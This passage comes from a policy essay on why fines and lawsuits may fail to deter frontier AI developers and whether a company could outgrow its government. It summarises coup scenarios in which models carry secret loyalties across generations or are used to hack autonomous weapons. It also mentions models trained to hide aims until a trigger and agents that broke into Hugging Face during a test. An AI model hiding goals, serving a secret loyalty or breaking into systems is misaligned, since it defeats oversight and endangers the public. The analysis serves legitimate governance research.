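American courts could not award such sums today. Weil told AXRP that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution's due process clause limits their ratio to ordinary compensation. In the example that ratio is 810 to 1. Trout doubts that courts could apply the scheme well even if the law allowed it. Injuries related to an uninsurable risk may be hard to find, juries would be guessing at the probabilities, and a company might consider good lawyers a safer investment than better safety. Weil responds to the worry about juries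 that individual awards can be wildly inaccurate as long as they are about right on average, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability in general gives developers who fear lawsuits less reason to investigate their own products and publish what they find, even though the public depends on them for most of what it knows about these risks. Awards as large as those Weil has in mind would presumably give developers even more reason to stay ignorant. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to look for harm or to disclose it, but he thinks any version of liability would still need to be accompanied by rules imposed in advance.

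Weil accepts that his scheme has a more basic limit, because it needs near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, and with ten they can cover ten times that loss. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion in any one case, the first ratio covers a disaster that kills a million people and the second covers one that kills 10,000. Covering extinction, again counting only people now alive, would take eight million near misses per catastrophe. A system that behaved well until it could safely stop doing so might cause no near misses before a catastrophe. Weil thinks that if near misses seem likely to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with new drugs.

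Trout prefers to charge developers directly. Under his plan, the government would provide insurance against AI disasters and collect a fee for each large training run, based on the risk estimated in a survey of experts. The developer would pay before training, whether or not an accident followed.

### Law that arrives late

Some developers may expect the state to keep all its power but the law to act too late. Such a developer profits from the breach for a few years and then pays the fine, so delay weakens the fine only through discounting, which reduced a $1 billion expected fine to $683 million over four years in the earlier example. A legislature can cancel that effect by charging interest. A $2 billion fine that grew by 10% a year would reach $2.93 billion after four years and deter as well as a $2 billion fine due immediately. Interest does not help if the developer is sure that no court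 will be able to act by then.

Delay is harder to remedy when no rule exists yet. Axios reports that an EU product-liability directive will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software from December 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared. Legislatures rarely punish conduct that was lawful at the time, so a developer keeps most of what it earned before the rule took effect. To avoid this, the state has to write the rule early or give an official the power to stop dangerous work immediately.

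A slow court can also make an insolvent company reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the judgment. Suppose it owns $100 billion and expects to owe $300 billion. If it does nothing, its owners will lose everything. It could instead rush out a new system with a 10% chance of earning $500 billion and a 90% chance of causing another $300 billion of harm. If the gamble succeeds, the owners pay the judgment and keep $300 billion, so the gamble is worth $30 billion to them, even though it can be expected to do far more harm than good. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in financial trouble might gamble by racing even faster towards superhuman AI.

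Weil's scheme also depends on timing, because only lawsuits that end before takeoff can restrain a developer that expects a decisive advantage. Suppose such a developer expects takeoff in five years, no state could collect a fine afterwards, and a lawsuit takes three years. Then only incidents in the next two years can cost it anything. If near misses happen about once a year, the chance of at least one in that time is 86%. With an $81 billion award and a 50% chance that the plaintiffs win, the expected cost is about $35 billion, more than three times the $10 billion that a one-point increase in the developer's chance of winning was worth in the earlier example. If near misses happen once a decade, the chance is 18% and the expected cost is only about $7 billion, too little to deter the same shortcut. A developer that expects takeoff within three years can ignore these lawsuits, and one that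 expects it a little later has a strong reason to prolong them.

One possible near miss occurred in July 2026. METR reported the following month that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios found that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Under Weil's scheme, a lawsuit over it could raise the question of what the same behaviour might have done elsewhere.

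### How the four reasons differ

| Why the penalty fails to deter | What the developer believes | What happens to the developer | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Someone will outgrow the state before the penalty falls due | It gains if it is the winner, and otherwise answers to whoever is | Penalties and rules that take effect before takeoff, or proof that the state will keep its power |
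| Bankruptcy | The harm could exceed its assets | It loses all it owns | Bonds, insurance, safety rules, criminal penalties |
| Catastrophe | No court will survive, or no sum could compensate | It suffers with everyone else | Advance rules, or charges based on near misses |
| Delay | The state will keep its power but act late | It profits for a time, then pays | Interest, faster courts, earlier rules |

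Doubling the fine offsets about seven years of delay at a 10% discount rate, but it has no effect on a company that already owes more than it owns. In the cases of decisive advantage and catastrophe, doubling the fine makes up for a 50% chance that nobody will be able to collect it.

Those two beliefs reduce the expected fine in the same way, but they give developers different incentives. A developer that expects to win has a reason to hurry, while one that expects a disaster has a reason to slow down, at least if that would make the disaster less likely. A government that convinces developers it will stay in control can restore the fear of punishment in those that expected to become too powerful to punish, but not in those that expect nobody to be left alive.

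### A developer that expects to win or die

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 45% chance that its system will put it beyond the reach of any government, a 45% chance that the system will kill everyone, and a 10% chance that takeoff will not happen. The government threatens a $50 billion fine and has a 50% chance of winning its case. A company that expected the future to resemble the present would count this as an expected loss of $25 billion. This developer counts only the 10% of futures in which a court could still act, so its expected loss is $2.5 billion.

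In those futures, however, the developer has probably spent most of its money preparing for a takeoff that never happened. If it has $5 billion left, the expected fine is $250 million, 1% of what the government intended. Most of that reduction comes from the developer's belief in a decisive advantage and its fear of catastrophe, and the rest comes from bankruptcy. A $500 billion fine would deter no better, because the company could lose only $5 billion.

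Personal penalties would not depend on the company's assets. Ramakrishnan suggests making officers and directors liable for certain catastrophic harms if they failed to hire independent investigators, and executives could also go to prison. But in this example the chance of punishment is 5%, and the people facing it have already accepted a 45% chance of dying, perhaps because they think a rival will build the same system if they stop.

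A penalty is most likely to deter such a developer now, while the company is rich and the courts can still compel it to pay. Even now, a penalty can be too large. If a near miss led to a judgment larger than the company's assets, its owners would lose nothing more by speeding up, and a takeoff before the payment date might spare them the loss. A court could avoid this by setting an award that the company can survive, or by halting the company's most dangerous training until the case is over.

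## Could an AI developer become stronger than its own government?

A court can enforce an order to stop training a model because police can enter the company's building and switch off the machines. The argument about decisive advantage depends on a future in which the police would fail, or in which no government would dare to send them. Several researchers have described how this might happen. The strongest objections to their accounts are physical, since an AI company consists largely of buildings, chips, power lines and staff, all on some state's territory.

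### How much power it takes to escape a sanction

A developer could escape a fine without being militarily stronger than its government. Besides overpowering the state, it could make the state dependent on it, capture the government politically or outlast the courts. These positions protect it from different sanctions.

A developer that overpowers the state can resist arrest and seizure by force, so no threat of punishment has any effect on it.

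A state is dependent on a developer if it could overpower the developer but cannot manage without its systems. The state could probably still collect a $2 billion fine, much as governments fine banks and arms manufacturers they need, because the service continues afterwards. Closing the company or imprisoning its leaders would also hurt the state, so threats to do so would be much less effective. The developer might even threaten to withdraw its systems over a fine, and the state would then have to give way or seize them.

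A developer has captured a government if the officials in charge choose not to enforce the law against it, or rewrite the law to suit it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that leading companies could make a temporary advantage permanent by shaping national and international regulation while they have the influence. Capture protects a developer from both large and small sanctions, but only in the captured country and only while its allies hold office. The European Union could still fine a company with allies in the US federal government, and US states and private plaintiffs could still sue it unless Congress stopped them.

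Outlasting the courts means dragging out a case for years. The company still has to pay eventually unless it reaches one of the other three positions before the case ends, or the authorities give up.

| Position of the developer | A $2 billion fine | Closure or forfeiture of the company |
|---|---|---|
| It overpowers the state | Void | Void |
| The state depends on it | Probably still collectable | The state is reluctant to use it |
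| It has captured the government | Void at home while its allies hold office | Void at home while its allies hold office |
| It outlasts the courts | Late, so worth less | Still effective if a judge can act quickly |

The loss-of-enforcement probability, q, therefore differs between sanctions. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that it will overpower the state, a 15% chance that the state will depend on it and a 20% chance of a captured government, with no overlap. Then q is 0.22 for the fine, which a dependent state would still enforce, and 0.37 for forfeiture, which it would not. If the authorities have a 50% chance of winning, the expected loss from forfeiting a $1 trillion company falls from $500 billion to $315 billion, still far more than the $10 billion that an extra percentage point of winning was worth in the earlier example. Dependence thus weakens the heavy sanctions that deter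 best, but not small fines, which matter little to a company pursuing a trillion-dollar prize.

### How a lead of months could make a state dependent

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that people will increasingly depend on AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already do, because AI systems now find security flaws so quickly that developers need AI's help to patch them in time. Auditors may need AI to follow fraud that is too fast and too widespread for people to trace, and police may need drones to stop murders by drone. Eventually every country's armed forces would rely on AI to hold off other countries' forces.

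Dependence on AI gives one company power over the state only if the government cannot switch to another company's systems. At present it could switch, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But a short lead widens once AI speeds up AI research, and Cotra thinks the leader might then quickly build systems that outclass all the others. If the leader were Anthropic, for instance, the public would have to rely on Claude to protect it from Claude. The police and the army would depend wholly on one supplier. If that supplier had trained its systems to follow its chief executive rather than the lawful chain of command, the government would in effect be full of foreign agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best model to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten the army.

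*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. In that case, a four-month lead would equal the difference between GPT-2, which could write a coherent paragraph, and ChatGPT. More or better chips would add to this. The estimate assumes full automation, which no company has reported.

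Davidson and his co-authors also estimate how much work such a company could do. They take the computing power that the largest AI company might have in 2030, about 10^23 operations a second, and divide it by the amount that would match a human brain, which published estimates put between 10^13 and 10^17. The result is between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work around the clock, nearly five times the hours of an American employee, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the company's workforce would be between a quarter of that size and 2,500 times as large. They favour the high end, but the range is too wide to show that a company would outmatch a government.

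### How far apart developers are now

If a few months' lead could become decisive, it matters who has one. In November 2026 no developer had much of a lead, at least among models on sale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) reports that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 174 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, but only at its most expensive setting. One setting down, the leading models tied at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

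Open-weight models are also close behind. Anyone can download their trained parameters, so a government can run them on its own machines without asking a developer. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The lag is longer for hacking, the skill most relevant to resisting a state. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, compared with six to ten months for previous open models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

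These figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost half, so a measured gap of four months may really be nearly eight. The gap may also be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, reported that Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models, might slip to nine months behind as access to chips tightens and American companies make their models harder to copy.

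Comparing public models also leaves out the models that developers haven't released. In November OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text, where lower scores are better. As Parekh reads the chart, GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.78, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra about 0.76 and an unreleased internal model about 0.73. The unreleased model therefore led the best public one by more than that model led its predecessor. These scores don't translate directly into skill at any task, and outsiders don't know what unreleased models the other companies have. Developers also restrict access to some models they release. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, only to approved security customers.

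At today's pace, none of these gaps would let a company defy a state. But if AI made three years of progress in four months, nine times the recent pace, a ten-day lead would be worth about three months of ordinary progress, and the four-month lag of open models would be worth three years. Whether such an acceleration is coming is disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI. The length of research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts of a fast takeoff predict. Naam concludes that tests with clear right answers overstate the systems' abilities because real work is messier.

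A short lead also gives the leader little time. If the second company is four months behind, it will reach full automation about four months after the first. By then the leader must have turned its lead into a position that rivals and the government cannot undo.

### How a small group could take power

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would help a small group stage a coup, even in an established democracy. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader, it could be secretly loyal to someone, or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. All three weaken an old protection, because AI could do the work of the soldiers, clerks and engineers whom rulers and plotters have always needed, and who might refuse to help.

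Open loyalty mostly helps presidents and generals, who can plausibly claim a right to command the machines. A coup of that kind would leave a developer subject to a stronger ruler, with no independent courts. The people who run AI companies are better placed to use the other two.

Once a company has replaced most of its engineers with AI, its chief executive could tell those systems to give the next generation a secret loyalty, and each generation could pass it on to the next. The armed forces would later use some of the company's models, or weapons that its models helped to design. Tests might not reveal the loyalty if the company's AI was much better than the examiners'. Researchers have already trained models that hide a simple aim until a signal appears, but Davidson and colleagues say that this kind of deception is easy to discover and that inserting a full secret loyalty today would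 take many people.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted use of their company's next model and gradually turn it to their own purposes. They could use it to hack into the army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and commandeering others. They would not need to control the whole army. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and sixty removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. But coups have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal, so these cases may be a poor guide to what would happen in the United States.

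Secret loyalty and hacking give a company military force only if the state has already automated much of its fighting. The danger therefore depends partly on a choice that governments have yet to make. Competition between countries may push them towards automation, as Davidson and colleagues expect, but a hacker could take over much less of an army in which people still fire the weapons.

The remaining military route is for a company to use its research lead to build its own force, without relying on the army. In one of the authors' scenarios, a company automates its own staff's work and then other kinds of work, raises trillions of dollars, and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government sues to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones, which attack senior officials and patrol the capital. The authors think a company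 would more plausibly build industrial dominance first and convert it to weapons only if challenged, since secretly building a private army from the start would be riskier.

In this scenario, the company becomes able to overpower the state by outlasting the courts. Complex antitrust cases often take years. American law permits a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively, and the company could hide its size behind subsidiaries and allied firms. If the government waited for a judgment, the factories might already exist by the time it came.

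A company might also grow more powerful than the state without breaking any law. Davidson and his co-authors mention this possibility but don't judge how likely it is. If a company kept growing faster than the rest of the economy, it could eventually buy most of a country's resources. Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion is about 0.3% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. If that revenue doubled every year while everything else grew by 3%, it would exceed the rest of the economy after about nine years. At the elevenfold growth of 2026, it would take two and a half years. But revenue is not the same as output, and few things that need power stations and factories can grow elevenfold even for one year. Until very late in its growth, the company would also need courts to recognise its ownership, and legislatures could tax it.

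### What limits a company's power

The computers that would make a developer powerful are hard to hide. The forecast of 10^23 operations a second corresponds to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which draws up to 700 watts. Even if newer chips needed only a fifth as much electricity for the same work, they would use 14 gigawatts, about the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors. A government can locate sites of that size from their power contracts and tell the grid operator to disconnect them. Developers also rely heavily on other companies for computing, and those companies must obey the law. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. These commitments are largely contracts with cloud and chip companies.

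States already use this kind of control against companies abroad. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, had postponed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips. The US Department of Commerce had recently tightened its rules on Asian data centres that lease chips to Chinese customers. The US government has more direct means of controlling a company in San Francisco, including search warrants and arrests. But it might be unwilling to use them if it relied on the company's AI to defend its hospitals, banks and army from attack, because it would be disabling its own defences.

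Many arguments against a decisive advantage concern states, and not all of them apply to companies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the claim that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would dominate the others militarily. They find that this would require both a sudden leap in progress, since rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene, and systems that can defeat nuclear deterrence. They think a state could hardly keep such a project secret, because its energy use, supply chains and researchers would give it away.

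The points about secrecy and gradual progress apply more strongly inside a country. Officials can inspect a site instead of photographing it from orbit. A foreign rival that feared an American project might have to consider bombing a data centre and risking war, while the American government could use a court order. Nuclear deterrence does not apply in the same way, because no government would threaten a nuclear strike on its own territory to stop a company. A company could therefore escape a fine without having to defeat nuclear weapons. It would have to deal with police and soldiers only if someone ordered them to act and they obeyed.

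Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI system could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, the company, project leader or officials who controlled it would also have an overwhelming advantage over their own country. A government that supports a company in order to gain such a system therefore cannot consistently assume that it would be safe from the company. This reasoning depends on a system with that much power, which they assume for the sake of argument.

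The risk of model theft is another objection to decisive advantage, but it is weaker when the opponent is the developer's own government. On a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a determined attack by a leading state, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could reach level four or five within a few months. A foreign state that stole the best model could keep pace with the developer's country, but this would help the police in the developer's country only indirectly, by making it less likely that a single company had a model nobody else could match. Domestic rivals help a government more, because it can buy from the second-best developer to check on the best. It can also demand a copy of the leader's model by law, as long as the leader still obeys.

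Military strength also depends on the quantity of weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe (2023) on earlier general-purpose technologies, which found quick military dominance unlikely because armies need large quantities of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so better designs may not soon lead to enough of them. This limits a company even more than a state, because a company starts unarmed and has no legal right to build an arsenal. It matters less for hacking and secret loyalty, which use weapons the state already has. A company that tried to win in months would probably need these methods, because building weapons in factories takes longer.

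AI also strengthens states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automated police and armed forces could watch people far more closely and might break up unrest before it became a threat. The paper considers this a danger to citizens, but closer surveillance would also make it easier to detect a company plotting against the government. How much these systems strengthened the government against their supplier would depend on who could change the software. If only the developer could update and inspect them, the government would depend on the company it wanted to supervise for its own protection.

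The developer might also lose control of what it builds, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very rapid progress makes this more likely.

These limits make it unlikely that a company could quickly overpower a large state by open force, unless the state had already automated its army or progress was far faster than the evidence so far suggests. It is much easier to imagine the state becoming dependent on the company. That would require no conspiracy or factories, only a lead that lasts long enough for agencies to build their work around one supplier. A dependent state could still collect fines from the company.

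### The East India Company

The East India Company, a London trading firm that came to rule much of India, had about 260,000 soldiers by 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament had regulated the company in 1773 and 1784, and it still took over the company's rule in India in 1858.

Each step came when the Company was weak or needed something. In 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for help. It received a loan of £1.4 million, and Parliament limited its dividends and put a governor-general and council, chosen by Parliament, in charge of Bengal. The 1784 Act gave a board of ministers power over its political and military affairs. The Company's right to trade and govern came from a charter that Parliament renewed every twenty years. The 1813 renewal ended its monopoly on trade with India, and the 1833 renewal ended its right to trade at all. In 1857 a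 large part of its army rebelled, and the Crown took over its territories and troops the following year.

The Company's army was much smaller in 1773 and 1784 than it later became, so the first two Acts are weak evidence about whether a state can control a company with twice its soldiers. The 1833 Act is a better test, because the Company still had the larger army and gave up its trade without armed resistance. Its soldiers were months away by sea, and most were Indians who had enlisted to serve in India. Its directors, shareholders, warehouses and auctions were in London, where magistrates could act against them. Its officers were British subjects who mostly hoped to go home rich, and its ships needed the protection of the Royal Navy.

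The government's dependence on the East India Company's money and the Company's influence in Parliament protected it better than its soldiers did. From 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament held its stock or had made fortunes in India. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill that would have taken control away from the directors. The Company campaigned against the bill, the king put pressure on the House of Lords, and the Lords rejected it. Parliament passed a milder act in 1784. Political influence won the Company time and better terms, but it could not prevent state control permanently.

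Punishment after the event was the least effective way to control the East India Company. The Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, in 1787 for corruption and cruelty in India. His trial lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal, ten years after he had left the country. Parliament controlled the Company mainly by attaching conditions to loans and charters while the Company still needed them.

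Most differences between an AI developer and the Company would favour the developer. The developer's power would be in the same country as the government, or on the government's own networks, while the Company's was on the other side of the world. The Company had no technological lead over the state, since both used the same kinds of guns and ships. Its officers had divided loyalties and its soldiers could mutiny, but AI systems that obeyed one person might present neither problem. Above all, the Company took about half a century to build its army, from its conquest of Bengal in 1757 to the early 1800s. Parliament passed its first serious Act sixteen years after the conquest, which would be far too slow for a takeoff that lasted months.

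The East India Company's history is poor evidence that the prospect of later state control deters misconduct. The Company kept collecting its land tax in Bengal during the famine of 1770, which killed a large part of the population. The British state was strong enough to punish the people responsible but never did.

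## What developers and their staff say they expect

The limits on a company's power restrain a developer only if its managers believe in them, so what managers and staff expect matters separately from what is likely to happen.

A developer that expects a decisive advantage for itself holds four beliefs at once:

1. A fast takeoff is coming.
2. Whoever leads it will gain a lasting lead.
3. That lead will exceed the power of the state.
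4. We will be the leader.

People who express one of these beliefs do not necessarily hold the others. An engineer who expects AI to automate research next year may assume that courts will still be able to fine her employer, and an executive who says that rivals will never catch up may be thinking of market share. Together, the first three beliefs raise q, the probability that enforcement is lost. The fourth determines whether the developer expects to win the prize.

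The beliefs also have to be strong. Suppose a manager thinks that a fast takeoff is 80% likely, that a lasting lead is 80% likely if it happens, and that such a lead has an 80% chance of exceeding the state's power. These beliefs contribute 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, to q. In the earlier example of a company that risked forfeiting $1 trillion, skipping a precaution to raise the chance of winning by ten percentage points was worthwhile only if q was above 0.8. For these three beliefs alone to raise q that high, the manager would have to put each at about 93%.

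### A fast takeoff

Several executives expect AI to pass human ability very soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", that AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years, although he conceded that the trend behind this forecast might not continue. He also suggested there that AI systems might be only one or two years from building their successors without help. According to Common Dreams, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities.

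These forecasts are about when AI will pass human ability, not how fast it will improve afterwards. Someone can expect AI to match the best researchers by 2028 but expect the next advances to take years, because experiments need time and chips. A developer who expects this still has reason to worry about being fined.

Anonymous interviews give a better idea of what researchers think. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies (defined in the study as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), four had left one of those companies, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

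The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until growth is exponential and no longer requires people. All but two participants were comfortable discussing this as the natural result of automating AI research. Seventeen described much the same path, from coding tools to systems that do research by themselves, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when and how quickly this would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff.

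The study is weak evidence of how common these views are. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part. The interviewers chose seven of them for their publications on the subject and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who take the idea seriously are probably overrepresented. The definition also sets no speed, so exponential growth with a doubling time of three years would satisfy it, though that would not be a fast takeoff. But the interviews took place before Claude's share of "led" research at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26%, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

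Two earlier studies had even smaller samples. Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about automating their own work. Two expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, which might automate half or more of what they did. Two others expected much less. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Leibowich and colleagues gave five researchers a scenario of full automation and asked what would slow it down.

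Researchers also disagree about what is happening now. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the start of a feedback loop, while others consider it fairly mundane. Field writes in the newsletter The Attack Surface that AI companies often claim publicly to be on track for recursive self-improvement. He expects physical limits to prevent unlimited growth, but notes that many researchers think AI could still go far beyond human intelligence.

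People inside these companies have expected rapid progress before. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sent his colleagues a forecast that OpenAI (2024) later published with other early emails. He thought robotics should be completely solved within three years. He also thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. That would require the right algorithm, which he expected to take another two to four years to find. On this forecast, AGI could have arrived between 2023 and 2025. A developer that had relied on it to ignore all penalties due after 2025 would now have to pay them.

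### A lasting lead

In 2023, when Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, it told potential investors that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023, citing documents obtained by TechCrunch).

The pitch refers to companies in the plural, so Anthropic was describing a leading group, not a single winner. It is less clear whom "anyone" includes. If it means only newcomers that had not yet trained a comparable model, the claim is an ordinary one about the high cost of entering a market and has no bearing on whether a court could collect a fine. If it means every company outside the group, a government could still choose among several leaders and use one to check another. The models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, and open-weight developers are still only months behind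 the leaders, but the pitch was about the cycles after those models.

Most of the other statements about lasting leads are about countries. Amadori and colleagues quote an article on chip exports in which Amodei, writing about the United States and China, said that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. In his January essay, he warned that the leader in powerful AI might keep extending its lead, and that this leader must not be an authoritarian country. In his June essay, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

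An executive who expects his own government to gain a decisive advantage has little reason to think he will escape its regulation, unless he also expects that government to be friendly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger claim in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amadori and colleagues quote his view that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". His claim depends on a fast takeoff, so only someone who also expects one needs to worry about it.

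A lead would last longer if the leader kept its best models to itself, and many researchers expect companies to do this. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten thought companies would use models capable of research only internally, four expected companies to release them, and six thought it would vary. Twelve of the study's 25 participants mentioned that companies want to avoid helping competitors. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, and one of them estimated that $100,000 of computing might buy as much research as $1 million in salaries.

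Ten participants also mentioned financial pressure against secrecy. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and need growing revenue to show investors. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public, but not necessarily from government agencies. A state with access to a company's best model would be in a much stronger position than the public, so withholding the model from the public need not weaken the courts.

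### More power than the state

OpenAI's founders came close to stating the third belief in 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk, then its co-chair, wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew.

A week later Sutskever replied for himself and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman. The email is in the court record of Musk's later lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. Sutskever wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to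 build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes the remark about Hassabis to Musk, but in the email Sutskever is summarizing Musk's view. The article also quotes a 2016 email in which Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Both emails are evidence of what DeepMind's competitors feared, not of what DeepMind wanted.

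Sutskever and Brockman did not mention any government. They assumed that whoever controlled AGI could rule, which suggests either that they thought no state could stop that person or that they hadn't considered the matter. They admitted that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because thinking seriously about success had seemed hubristic. Musk made a similar assumption. He wanted a board of 12 people with "strong & sensible morals", or more like 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Both sides looked for protection in the company's own structure, and neither suggested relying on a court or a regulator.

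Other emails from the same people give the state a larger role. When Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015, he promised that it would obey and aggressively support all regulation. In July 2017 Brockman outlined a path that began with a nonprofit until the end of the year, then a for-profit company, then a government project, with question marks for its date. If the founders expected the government to own the work by the time it became dangerous, they had no reason to think that a private company would outgrow the government. Brockman's line is only a few words long, though, and he wrote it two months before the warning about dictatorship.

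The founders repeated some of this under oath in 2026. Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California. Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that OpenAI began partly because its founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and Musk suggesting it might pass to his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk's competing account, in which he was the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

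Altman had a reason to make Musk look power-hungry, so his testimony is weaker evidence than the emails. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome does not settle what either man expected AGI to do to governments.

Amodei has considered the third belief more directly than any other executive discussed here. His January essay lists those who might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He wrote that companies have the data centres, models and expertise, and that some have daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, whom they could manipulate. But he also wrote that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that most of what they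 would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

Amodei holds a limited version of this belief. He thinks a company could become dangerously powerful, and he suggested that companies promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing without oversight. But he also expects the law to remain an obstacle. In his June essay, he mentioned the East India Company and the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when businesses became strong enough to capture the state, and called for checks on both companies and governments.

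He fears AI systems more than the companies. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a "country" of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Wang's post was also mainly about people losing control to machines, and he opposed a "handover" of society to AI. Such fears raise q, but they don't lead a developer to expect a prize.

The clearest rejection of the third belief, that a company will become too powerful for the government to stop, comes from a scientist at a frontier company. When Field and colleagues asked what would happen if a company kept its research systems to itself, the scientist answered that the US government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them". Seven of the 25 participants expected some kind of government intervention, though some thought it would be gradual.

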